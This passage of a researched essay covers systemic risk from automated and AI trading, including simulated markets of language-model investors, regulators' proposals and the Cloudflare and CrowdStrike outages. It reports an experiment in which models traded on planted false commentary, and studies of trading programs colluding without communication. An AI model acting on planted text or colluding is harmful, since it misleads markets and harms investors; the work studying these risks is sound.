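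The outcome also depended on only one firm having the fault. If ten large brokers had bought the same router from one supplier and made the same mistake on the same morning, all ten might have needed rescuing at once, and the investors who might have rescued them could have been in trouble too. Something similar happened on a small scale within Knight, when the failed repair spread the fault from one server to all eight.

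The accident counts against the sceptics' argument that institutions respond in time. The regulator had already identified the danger, published a realistic example and put a rule in force. Knight's managers believed they were complying, and it was only after a large loss and an investigation that the required checks were shown to be missing.

### Controls since 2012 and trading by AI agents

Compliance with the rule is still uneven. In 2017 FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, found firms using "soft" blocks in bond trading, which warned that an order broke a limit but did not stop it (*Market Access Controls*). FINRA's more recent *Market Access Rule* describes firms that set limits too high for their business, exempt some types of order, or lack a proper procedure for reversing temporary increases in limits. Others rely on a supplier's controls without understanding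 how they work, which could leave many firms with the same weakness. One recommended practice that would have been useful at Knight is to compare prices with the price when the first child order went out, which measures the combined effect of the orders that follow.

European supervisors have also found differences in how firms and countries apply such controls. ESMA (2026), the European Union's markets regulator, issued a briefing in February 2026 on pre-trade controls, testing, outsourcing and the use of AI in trading. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, trading still counts as algorithmic when people intervene, if a program sets any detail of the order for purposes other than routing or post-trade processing. A firm therefore cannot avoid the rules just by having a person approve orders.

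The newest question is how to control AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little or no human involvement. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, includes trade execution among the uses that brokers are beginning to explore. The article creates no new requirements, and existing rules continue to apply. FINRA's advice became more cautious in December 2026. Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that the suggested safeguards include giving agents no access to trading or payment systems, logging their actions in detail, and making clear who can shut them down. These are suggestions, and a firm that wants an agent to trade cannot follow the first.

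Few firms seem to be at that point. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), professional traders said the risk of rogue agents is one reason they expect to keep their jobs for a while. Small investors may get such tools sooner. In June 2026, Democrats on a House of Representatives committee asked the SEC's chairman about agents on retail trading platforms, including whether AI developers would be accountable, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

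A pre-trade limit should work as well on an agent's orders as on Power Peg's, because it does not depend on how the program reached its decision. But the agent must not be able to change the limit, which makes the rule that brokers control their own checks more important. Human approval is less promising at this speed. In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) says firms are unlikely to be able to keep a human in the loop for everything agents do. She also asks whether markets need kill switches that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She is concerned that agents at different firms may react to the same event in the same way, which could destabilise a market even if every firm stayed within its own limits.

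## Simulated markets of AI investors

AI agents do not yet do most of the trading in any real market, so economists and computer scientists have built small artificial markets, with programs as the investors, to test whether better trading systems would make markets safer. Their results seem to conflict, mainly because the experiments test different ways investors can end up acting alike.

### The hot stove

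Anand and colleagues, whose bulletin summarises their 2025 working paper *Ex Machina*, simulated investors in a mutual fund. Each investor decides whether to stay or redeem, which means selling their shares back to the fund. An investor who redeems gets a small but certain return. One who stays can earn more, but gets nothing if the fund fails, and heavy redemptions can make it fail. The outcome also depends on the fundamentals, or how well the fund's investments are doing. If they are bad enough, the fund fails whatever investors do. If they are good enough, it survives even if everybody redeems, so nobody has a good reason to leave.

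Some of the simulated investors used Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates what each action is worth and adjusts the estimate after every payoff. Others were language models that read a description of the situation and reasoned about it. The Q-learning investors all redeemed, even when the fundamentals were strong. The language models never redeemed when the fundamentals were strong, but at intermediate levels some redeemed and others stayed, in proportions that were hard to predict.

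Anand and colleagues explain the mass redemptions by the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat which has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Suppose that redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 1.5 nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time. Staying is better on average, paying 1.35. If a program has correctly learned this average and moves its estimate 30 per cent of the way towards each new payoff, a single failure lowers the estimate to 0.945. That is less than 1, so the program redeems from then on. It then gets no new payoffs from staying, so the estimate remains at 0.945.

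A Q-learning program usually also tries random actions occasionally. In this invented example, one successful try would raise the estimate to 1.11 and free the program from the trap. But developers normally reduce this experimenting as training goes on, and a program that has stopped experimenting cannot correct an estimate that is too low.

In other simulations, trading programs have learned to coordinate in ways that raise their profits, but the Q-learning investors coordinated in a way that left them all worse off. The result probably applies less to real funds, because their performance is public. An investor who has redeemed can still look up what staying would have paid, and a developer could train a program on that figure as well. Anand and colleagues' experiment shows a danger of learning only from one's own payoffs, and a bank could check its trading programs for this problem.

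The language models had a different problem, because identical models with identical instructions formed different expectations of what the others would do. At intermediate fundamentals, it is sensible for an investor to do what the others do, whether that is staying or redeeming, and economic theory does not settle which will happen. Anand and colleagues found the differing expectations by using a language model to read the investors' written reasoning and record what each one expected.

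Anand and colleagues then gave each language model its own slightly inaccurate reading of the fundamentals. These investors behaved more alike, even though their information now differed. A private reading gives an investor a reason to expect one outcome over the other, because the other investors have probably received similar readings. The Q-learning investors did not respond to the readings. Agreement makes redemptions easier to predict but not necessarily smaller, because investors who all receive bad readings would presumably all redeem.

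### Why errors stop averaging out

The danger to a fund comes from whatever its investors have in common. Unpredictable investors are less of a danger if there are many of them and they decide independently, because the fund can then predict roughly how many will redeem.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to traders that are language models. It divides each trader's order into two parts. The first part varies with the gap between a share's value and its price, which is $20 if a share worth $120 trades at $100. This part is "corrective" because it pushes the price towards the share's value. The second part is a response to other things, such as recent price movements, the trader's remaining cash or a news story. This second part can be called the error, although some of it may be sensible.

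Suppose there are N traders, that each one's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus a term for every ordered pair. There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) pairs that contribute ρσ² each. An average is the sum divided by N, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by N²:

Var(average error) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

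The first term shrinks towards zero as traders join the market. The second does not contain N, so adding traders does not reduce it. If ρ = 0, the second term is zero and errors average out completely as N grows. The first term is zero when ρ = 1, and a million traders then err exactly as one would. The company in section two whose 10,000 programs all failed together is an example of ρ = 1.

Ross and colleagues estimate a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48.

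| Number of traders | Variance of the average error | Variance if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.000002 |

Most of the possible benefit comes from the first few traders. Dividing 0.021 by 0.010 gives 2.1, so even a very large group of these models is only about as reliable as two independent ones. Ross and colleagues drew groups of two to eight models from their results and found that the curve fitted them closely. The last two rows of the table depend on the formula alone, and they say larger populations still need to be tested.

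### More capable models make more similar choices

To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the price's volatility, and analysts' opinions. The researchers ran each scenario five times per model and averaged the answers. They then used regression to remove the part of each model's orders explained by the gap between price and value, and compared what was left for all 21 pairs of models.

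The more capable the two models in a pair were, the more closely their remaining choices agreed. Ross and colleagues found this both with Elo ratings, which were based on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Neither measures trading ability. A pair's average Elo rating, together with whether the same company had made both models, accounted for 47.5 per cent of the variation in correlation. With MMLU-Pro in place of Elo, the figure was 58 per cent. Whether the models came from the same company made no statistically significant difference, so a regulator could not assume that a market was diverse just because its traders used models from several companies.

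Ross and colleagues offer two possible reasons but test neither. Capable models may find the same patterns because they learn from overlapping data. Or later training towards answers people prefer may push different models towards the same style of response.

The finding is plausible, and it resembles the shared weakness of the Go programs in section three, but the evidence for it is weaker than the statistics make it appear. The 21 pairs come from seven models, each appearing in six pairs, so they are not 21 independent pieces of evidence. Most of the models were also small and cheap, such as GPT-5-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, although the paper calls them frontier models. A weak model that answers erratically won't correlate strongly with any other, and averaging five answers removes only some of that noise. Part of the apparent convergence may therefore just be better models answering more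 consistently.

Higher correlation need not mean higher risk, because the floor is ρσ² and a better model may have a smaller σ² as well as a larger ρ. If the correlation doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 while the variance halved, the floor would not change. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that capability can affect both terms, but report a trend only for the correlation. Their method also counts any shared response to trends or analysts as error, but some of the agreement between capable models may come from reading the same useful information correctly.

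### Accurate prices and a false story

Ross and colleagues next put language models into a simulated market for one asset. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. The other traders were "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. The price moved with the balance of buy and sell orders. Ross and colleagues raised the share of language models in steps and measured the average gap between the price and the true value.

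The price became more accurate with every increase in the share of language models. When all the traders used the same model, the price's average distance from the true value was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reverse of their ranking on the general capability tests. Gemini priced best because it placed the largest orders for a given gap between price and value, while Sonnet traded most cautiously. The correlation between traders did no harm in this market because they could all see a roughly accurate estimate of the asset's value, and their agreement moved the price towards the true value sooner.

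The result reversed when the traders shared false information. In every round, each language model received eight pieces of commentary, all stating that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and that traders should use a lower figure. When the true value rose to 120 and the price was still near 100, the commentary implied a value below 100, so a trader who believed it sold when it should have bought. The average pricing error was five to seven times as large with only language models in the market as with only noise traders, because the noise traders' random mistakes cancelled out.

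With neutral commentary, every order from all three models moved the price in the right direction. With the false commentary, the proportion fell to 68 per cent for Gemini, 54 per cent for Haiku and 42 per cent for Sonnet. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, therefore did worse than chance, perhaps because it followed the commentary more faithfully.

This may not count as a failure of reasoning, since the commentary was closer to an instruction than to a rumour and the models had no way to check it. Professional investors who read eight unanimous reports might also have sold, but Ross and colleagues did not test any. The simulated market also had no investors with better information. In a real market, an investor who knew the story was false could profit by buying, which would push the price back up. The experiment is best read as a test of what happens when such investors are missing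 or too small to move the price.

Ross and colleagues propose that regulators audit how similarly a whole population of models behaves, in addition to testing each model. A regulator could send the same invented scenarios to many firms' trading systems and compare the resulting orders. Firms have little reason to make this comparison themselves, because each does best by using the most capable model it can buy, even if the market would be safer with a wider variety of models.

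Using a variety of models would reduce only some of the correlation. In an appendix, Ross and colleagues separate errors caused by the model family from errors caused by the traders' common situation. Mixing families removes much of the first kind but none of the second. In their simulation, the largest source of the second kind was the traders' identical starting holdings, which made them run out of cash or shares at about the same time. That is partly an artefact of the design, though real investors who own the same popular shares can have a similar problem.

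### Less copying than among people

Only one of these teams compared its AI investors directly with human ones. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated with AI investors a 2009 experiment by the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, who studied herding among 32 finance professionals in London. Herding here means ignoring one's own information and following other traders.

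In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Traders act one at a time and can see earlier trades. Each gets a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, that is correct 70 per cent of the time. The price starts at 50. If the first trader buys, the price rises to 70, because everyone concludes that the trader's signal was probably white. If the second trader's signal is blue, the two signals cancel out and the asset is worth 50 to that trader, who should sell at 70. In this version, the best choice is always to follow one's own signal.

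In a second version, herding can be profitable. The price reflects only a 15 per cent chance that there is any news, so it adjusts slowly and rises only to about 58 after two purchases. A trader with a signal knows that there is news and therefore gives the two purchases more weight. Even with a blue signal, that trader should value the asset at about 69 and buy.

Hansen and Lee gave these tasks to four language models and averaged the results. Depending on the version, the models followed their own signals in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, against 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. The models made trades that ignored their signals in at most 9 per cent of decisions, and the professionals did so in about 20 per cent. Most of these trades by the models went against the crowd. If anything, the models relied too much on their own information, and they still tended not to herd even after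 Hansen and Lee told them when herding would pay.

In a further test, Hansen and Lee changed the colours of the signals to green and red. When green meant good news, the models did as well as before, but when red meant good news, they made very few rational decisions. People used to traffic lights might also be slower with the reversed colours. But if thousands of trading programs have learned the same convention from their training data, they will all misread the same unusual message in the same direction.

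These results are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues, because investors can make similar trades without copying one another. In Ross and colleagues' 64 scenarios, the models' orders were correlated even though no model could see what another had done. Language models may therefore reduce bubbles that come from investors chasing one another while increasing the danger from a mistake that the models all make separately. Hansen and Lee could not detect this danger because their design gives traders different signals. They say that they did not try to model a realistic market and that concerns about firms using similar models lie outside their study.

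### Bank runs among language models

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) studies decisions that change the situation of those who decide later. In its main experiment, 15 depositors have money in one bank for 12 rounds. The bank can repay everyone with interest if most of them wait. It pays withdrawals from its cash first and then by selling assets early at a discount. At a discount of 30 per cent, a payment of 1 uses up assets that would have been worth 1.43 if the bank had kept them, so each withdrawal paid this way leaves less for the remaining depositors.

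Fu and colleagues also simulated a company whose eight lenders can renew their loans or demand repayment, and a crowdfunding project that needs 14 of its 15 possible backers. They ran each setting five times with each of seven language models, using copies of a single model in every run. Although nobody told the models to cause trouble, the bank failed in 77 per cent of runs and the company defaulted in 83 per cent. The crowdfunding project failed in 23 per cent, probably because backers could hesitate for a round without damaging it.

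Fu and colleagues then tried three kinds of advance commitment, which the simulation enforced. In the first, the bank or borrower paid participants who promised not to leave. In the second, it asked for the same promise without payment, and signers could leave after giving a round's notice. In the third, the participants organised a coalition among themselves. Real counterparts include the bonuses banks offer for keeping deposits in place and the standstill agreements lenders sign with a struggling company.

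| Share of runs that failed | No commitments | Paid promises | Unpaid agreement | Participants' coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 77% | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Company's loans | 83% | 49% | 37% | 43% |
| Crowdfunding | 23% | 3% | 14% | 14% |

Payment worked less well than one might expect for the bank and the company. A promised payment is a debt, which weakens the institution making it, so the bank offered few payments and received few commitments. More participants committed early under the unpaid schemes, and the others could then see that a run was less likely. Simulations in which more than 45 per cent of the money was committed within three rounds succeeded 82 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent when the share was 10 per cent or less. This doesn't prove that early commitment caused the success, because a model that tends to commit may also tend to stay.

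Results differed greatly between models. With coalitions, five of the seven models saved the bank in every run, while the two GPT models saved it in only one run out of ten. Without any scheme, DeepSeek's model saved the bank in all five runs. Fu and colleagues repeated the experiments with four of the models under easier and harder financial conditions. Even under the easier conditions, the bank survived in only 3 of 20 runs without commitments.

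The failure rates are not forecasts for real banks, because Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which the bank would survive if depositors cooperated and would probably fail if they did not. There was no deposit insurance and no central bank to lend in an emergency. The simulation may also have made runs more likely by asking each depositor for a probability of withdrawing and then drawing the decision at random. A depositor that reported 5 per cent in every round would have a 46 per cent chance of withdrawing at some point in 12 rounds, which could help to start a run.

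Fu and colleagues' results are more consistent with Anand and colleagues' than the high failure rates suggest. Anand and colleagues' language models disagreed only at intermediate fundamentals, where either outcome was possible, and Fu and colleagues placed all their experiments in a similar region. When decisions repeat, the few that leave first weaken the bank and give the others a reason to follow, so a disagreement that would be harmless in a single round can become a run.

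### From simulations to real markets

A simulation lets researchers change one thing at a time and know the true value of an asset, which is impossible on a stock exchange. But the traders in all these experiments were either general-purpose models with about a page of instructions or very simple learning programs. A firm would give its system private data, limits on its orders and much more training. This could make firms' systems less alike, or more alike if they all trained for the same goal. Hansen and Lee's colour test was easy for the firm to avoid, but a shared misreading of a new kind of news might not be.

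The comparison with humans matters most for judging whether AI would make markets more dangerous than they are now, because people also run on banks. Fu and colleagues mention Silicon Valley Bank, whose depositors asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in one day in March 2023. Without testing people in the same simulated bank, nobody can tell whether a failure rate of 77 per cent is worse than human depositors would produce. The experiments are more useful for comparing remedies, because if a scheme works on one group of simulated depositors but not on another, researchers can investigate why.

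Simulation cannot replace testing a firm's actual system. Results differ so much between models that a finding about last year's version may not hold for this year's, so a central bank would need to repeat the tests whenever firms changed models.

### What central banks propose

Central banks are now running their own experiments. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, citing its scenarios and simulations. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes one such experiment by the Bank for International Settlements (a bank that serves central banks), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The three banks will compare language models that manage portfolios with managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions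 that make their decisions more or less alike. The project had published no results by June 2026.

In a June 2026 speech, Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, argued that authorities must now ask whether anyone can observe and contain what firms' models do together, as well as whether each firm can use its models well. Besides the market-wide kill switch discussed in the last section, she raised the possibility of building public policy goals into the agents' objectives. An agent might, for example, accept a slightly worse price to avoid selling into a collapsing market. Competition makes this hard to sustain, because a firm whose agent holds back loses money to firms whose agents don't. A regulator would probably have to impose it on every firm.

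The experiments also add a reason to share Breeden's doubts about having a person approve everything an agent does. An approver can catch an order that is obviously wrong for the firm. But each order in Ross and colleagues' false-commentary test would have looked reasonable on its own, and the approver would probably have been reading the same commentary, so approval can slow a firm down without making its decisions any more independent of other firms' decisions.

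A market-wide halt has a similar limit. The pause on 6 May 2010 worked because buyers had reasons of their own to return. If the programs of most potential buyers are acting on the same false story, they will still be acting on it after a pause of five seconds or fifteen minutes. The halt would help only if somebody used the time to correct the story, or if investors with other information could enter the market. Anand and colleagues recommend circuit breakers against mass redemptions, but they report no test of one in their bulletin. Central banks could easily add halts to their simulated markets and see which kinds of run they stop.

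Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that Jonathan Hall, another Bank of England policymaker and an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, warned in a May 2024 speech that trading agents might collude undetected or amplify shocks. In October 2025 he told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In November 2026 he gave a more specific warning, that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. His warnings concern what agents could do if firms adopt them, so they are consistent with his 2025 answer about the risk at that time.

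The concern about collusion has some experimental support. Hansen and Lee cite a 2025 study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which reinforcement-learning programs, which learn from payoffs as Q-learning does, coordinated their trades and earned more than they could have under competition. The programs did not communicate with each other, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Laws against market manipulation usually require evidence of an agreement or intent, and there may be neither in such cases.

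The Financial Policy Committee's own assessment of November 2026 is closer to the worry about bank runs. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee thinks widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent did what its owner intended. It thinks agents still play only a limited part in the most important financial functions, and wants safeguards to increase as firms give agents more authority. Ross and colleagues cite *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, on the danger that firms with similar models will behave more alike and become harder to supervise.

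### How much autonomy firms allow

So far, financial firms have given AI agents little freedom to trade. The best recent evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them answered the detailed questions about agents. Firms could report more than one kind of use.

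| Use of AI agents | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Supporting people's decisions | 80% |
| Acting within predefined rules | 46% |
| Acting alone except where a person must approve | 22% |
| Acting with broad autonomy | 2% |

No more than 9 per cent expected to use agents within the next year for sensitive work such as executing trades or starting payments. The most common agents were for office productivity and writing software. Breeden likewise said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. 凤凰网, citing the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions.

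The survey is good evidence that the markets in these experiments do not exist yet, but it has some gaps. It counts firms rather than money, and 2 per cent of 105 is about two firms, which could be tiny or very large. The firms also reported on themselves. The figures cover only AI agents, not the older trading algorithms that already handle most share dealing.

Keeping people in charge of trades may also protect markets less than it protects firms. The variance formula applies to advice as well as to orders. If analysts at 80 firms ask similar models about the same news and usually accept the answers, their firms' trades will be correlated even though a person made every decision. Automation bias would strengthen the correlation. The 80 per cent of firms that use agents for decision support may therefore matter more to market stability than the 2 per cent that allow broad autonomy.

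The firms also depend on the same suppliers. Outside companies provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms considered highly important, up from 35 per cent in 2024, and the three largest providers accounted for 79 per cent of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. According to 凤凰网, only 24 per cent of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. A faulty update at one supplier could therefore disrupt many firms at once, even if none of them had allowed an AI agent to trade.

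## Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 and the case for staged deployment

On 18 November 2025 a faulty file at Cloudflare made websites around the world return error pages for about three hours. Cloudflare is an American company whose servers stand between websites and their visitors, delivering pages quickly and filtering out attacks. About 20 per cent of all websites use it, according to an estimate cited in Privacy Guides' *Cloudflare Explains Plan for Resilience After Multiple Outages* (2025). The network-monitoring service ThousandEyes (2025) lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the many services affected. The file belonged to a narrow system that only scores how likely a web request is to come from a bot.

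### From a database permission to a crash

Cloudflare's bot filter is a machine-learning model that scores every request, and website owners use the scores to decide which bots to block. The model bases each score on traits of the request, called features, and a feature file lists the ones it uses. Because bot operators change their tactics quickly, Cloudflare's systems generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in the network.

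In its post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025) traces the failure to a change that engineers made at 11:05 (all times are UTC) to permissions in the database behind the feature file. They wanted finer permissions so that one user's bad query would not affect others. The database stores its data in pieces on many machines and also offers a combined view of all the pieces. A query for a table's columns had previously returned only those of the combined view, but the new permissions added those of the underlying pieces. The program that built the feature file did not specify which set it needed, so it received both and wrote the duplicates into the file as extra features.

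The software that read the file reserved memory for at most 200 features, which seemed ample because the model used only about 60. The new file exceeded that limit. (Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which would make only about 120 features, and does not explain how it passed 200.) The programmers had not written code to handle an oversized file, so the software crashed. It ran inside the proxy, the program that handles customers' traffic, and the proxy then returned errors for all traffic that depended on the bot filter.

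The limit was a safeguard meant to stop any module from using too much memory. Like the German solar cut-off, it became dangerous because every machine had the same threshold and received the same trigger.

### A failure that came and went

Engineers were updating the database one part at a time. If the program queried an updated part, it produced a bad file; otherwise, it produced a good one. So the network failed, recovered and failed again until every part had been updated and all the files were bad. The engineers had staged the database change but not the release of the file that depended on it, so even the first updated part could bring down the whole network.

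Cloudflare's staff suspected an attack because internal faults rarely clear up by themselves. Several very large attacks had also taken place recently, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down at the same time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors reach customers (11:20 elsewhere in the post-mortem) |
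| 11:31 | An automated test detects a problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers move two internal services to an older proxy, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the cause |
| 14:24 | They stop new files from going out and test an old one |
| 14:30 | A good file reaches the network and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

Cloudflare detected the fault in a few minutes and made the main repair in less than an hour, but took two hours to diagnose the cause. Many customers could do little in the meantime. The login page of Cloudflare's control panel uses Turnstile, the company's test for telling people from bots. Turnstile had also failed, so customers who were not already logged in could not change their settings. Bypassing Cloudflare carried its own risks. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected firms to consider,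 including who had approved emergency routing changes and whether anyone planned to undo them.

### No wrong prediction

The harm came from software failures rather than from the model misjudging requests. The newer version of the proxy crashed before the model could score anything. The older version kept passing traffic but failed to generate real scores and gave every request a zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots turned away large numbers of real people. Websites on the older version that ignored the scores were unaffected.

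Testing the model's accuracy would therefore not have revealed the problem, and a more capable model reading the same file would have failed in the same way. The danger came from Cloudflare putting the model in the path of traffic in hundreds of cities and updating all the copies at once. The filter's narrowness limited the kind of harm it could do, as the sceptics would expect, but not how many visitors it locked out.

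### CrowdStrike's missing input

A similar fault had caused a worse breakdown on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes the Falcon sensor, a program that watches computers for signs of intrusion. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly updates the sensor with data files that describe suspicious behaviour to look for.

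CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a sensor released in February 2024 included a new template for such files. The template had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The early files all had a wildcard in the last field, which matches any value, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July a new file required a comparison in that field, so the sensor tried to read a 21st value, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows. A checking program had approved the file because its programmers had written it for a sensor that supplied 21 values.

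The file was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Doan and Day's *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (2024). That is about 109,000 devices for each minute the file was available. They made up under 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but TechTarget describes halted airline services and disruption at healthcare organisations and government agencies.

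Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Ten days later, on 29 July, CrowdStrike counted about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors as back online. Cloudflare recovered far sooner because its engineers could still send a good file to their own servers, whereas the crashed Windows computers could not download a correction.

The file contained matching rules that CrowdStrike's engineers had written. Falcon also includes AI models, but, as at Cloudflare, none was at fault. In its root-cause report, CrowdStrike promised changes at each point where the fault had gone undetected. It would check the number of inputs when building the sensor and again when running it, test every field with something other than a wildcard, and test each new file in the sensor's own interpreter. It would also release files in stages, let customers decide when and where to install them,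 and have two outside firms review the code.

### Releasing a change in stages

Both companies already released their software in stages. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes Cloudflare's procedure at that time. New software went first to a site that only employees used, then to one with a few non-paying customers, then to three "canary" sites with both paying and non-paying customers, and finally to the whole network. The full rollout could take hours or days. CrowdStrike likewise tried new sensor software on its own staff and then on early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

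Neither company applied these stages to its frequently updated data files. A data file can make a program run code that nobody has properly tested, such as Cloudflare's response to an oversized file or CrowdStrike's comparison with a 21st value. Engineers still tend to regard data as safer than software, because a data file can only make a program do what its code already allows. CrowdStrike customers who had stayed on an older sensor version for safety received the new data file at the same time as everyone else, and it crashed any sensor running version 7.11 or later.

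In December 2025 Cloudflare announced a programme to close this gap and gave it priority over all other work. The plan, *Code Orange* (2025), extends a system the company already used for software to configuration files, which contain the settings and data that determine how software behaves. *Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, explains how that system works. The engineers responsible for a service choose a measure of its health, such as the share of requests that end in a server error over ten minutes, and a threshold, such as 0.1 per cent. The system installs a change on one part of the network and compares the measure with the threshold. It then continues the rollout, pauses it, or restores the old version. Engineers also replay data from past incidents to see how quickly the system would have reacted.

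A network with 10 million users, for example, could limit the harm from a faulty change by releasing each change to 0.1 per cent of users, then to 1 per cent, 10 per cent and finally everyone, with ten minutes of checks after each stage.

| When the fault shows | Users reached without stages | Users reached with stages |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Only with paying customers, who join at the third stage | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
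| Only after an hour | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

With staged deployment, the change reaches a thousandth as many users. The outage should also be shorter, because the system can undo the change before anyone works out what is wrong with it. If the outage lasts 190 minutes without stages and 10 with them, the total disruption falls from 1.9 billion user-minutes to 100,000.

The last case is realistic. CrowdStrike's mismatch passed through the staged release of the sensor in February and crashed nothing until July, and Power Peg lay unused on Knight Capital's servers for nine years. Staging also depends on choosing the right measure. A bot filter that wrongly blocked 2 per cent of human visitors might cause no server errors, so a check on server errors would miss it. The first stages also expose some users to faults, at Cloudflare mainly employees and non-paying customers. Regulators follow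 similar reasoning when they grant permits for driverless cars in steps.

A file that changes every five minutes is awkward to deploy in stages. On the schedule above, a change takes 30 minutes to reach everyone, and by then the program has produced six newer files. The company must either update the file less often or have several versions spreading at once. Cloudflare does the latter with Workers, its service for running customers' programs, where it started more than 50 overlapping releases in one week of April 2026, but a file that changes every five minutes would need 2,016 releases a week.

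### Old files, open doors and closed doors

Staged deployment limits how many machines receive a bad file. Cloudflare also changed its machines so that, if a new file is unreadable, they keep using the last good one, which it calls "fail stale". This suits a bot filter well because a file that is a few minutes old is almost as good as a new one. Had this change been in place in November, Cloudflare would have lost only the latest adjustments to its bot detection.

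If there is no usable old file, engineers must choose between failing open and failing closed. A system that fails open lets traffic through without the check, and one that fails closed blocks it. Cloudflare now prefers the bot filter to fail open, since most website owners would rather admit some bots than lose all their visitors. A login system should usually fail closed. During the November outage Cloudflare Access, which controls who may enter companies' internal applications, showed an error page to everyone it could not verify and let none of them in. The old proxy's score of zero amounted to failing closed by accident, but only for websites that blocked bots.

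Failing open gives attackers a reason to try to crash the filter. The best choice may also differ between customers of the same service. A newspaper might accept an hour of bot traffic, while a site selling concert tickets might prefer to go offline until it could block resellers' bots. In December 2025 Cloudflare said that some of its services would probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed.

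Neither choice helps with a file that is readable but wrong. If a mistake in the data made the model treat every visitor with a certain browser as a bot, the machine would still load the file normally, and only a suitable health check or complaints from visitors would reveal the problem.

### Attackers who move faster than a staged release

The main objection to staged deployment is that security companies have to react quickly. Attackers often start using a weakness soon after it is published, and every customer still waiting for the update is exposed. If attackers could break into 1,000 websites an hour when none had the update, the 30-minute delay in the example schedule would allow about 480 break-ins that an instant update would have prevented. Some of these could do permanent damage, whereas an outage is usually temporary.

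According to Graham-Cumming, Cloudflare exempted its firewall rules from staging before 2019 so that it could respond quickly to attacks. In May of that year, the company's speed helped it protect customers from a serious flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, which attackers tried to exploit in sharply rising numbers soon after it became public. A change could reach practically every machine in Cloudflare's network within 2.3 seconds. On 2 July 2019, a rule with a badly written search pattern spread at this speed and used up the machines' processing power. Traffic dropped by about 80 per cent, and the outage lasted 27 minutes. Cloudflare then promised to stage its firewall rules, with a fast route for active attacks, and Graham-Cumming believed that such an outage would never happen again.

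None of the changes that caused these outages was an emergency, which weakens the argument for fast deployment. The 2019 rule was a minor revision running in a trial mode that blocked nothing. The November 2025 outage began with routine database maintenance, and CrowdStrike's file was a routine update to gather information about possible new attack techniques.

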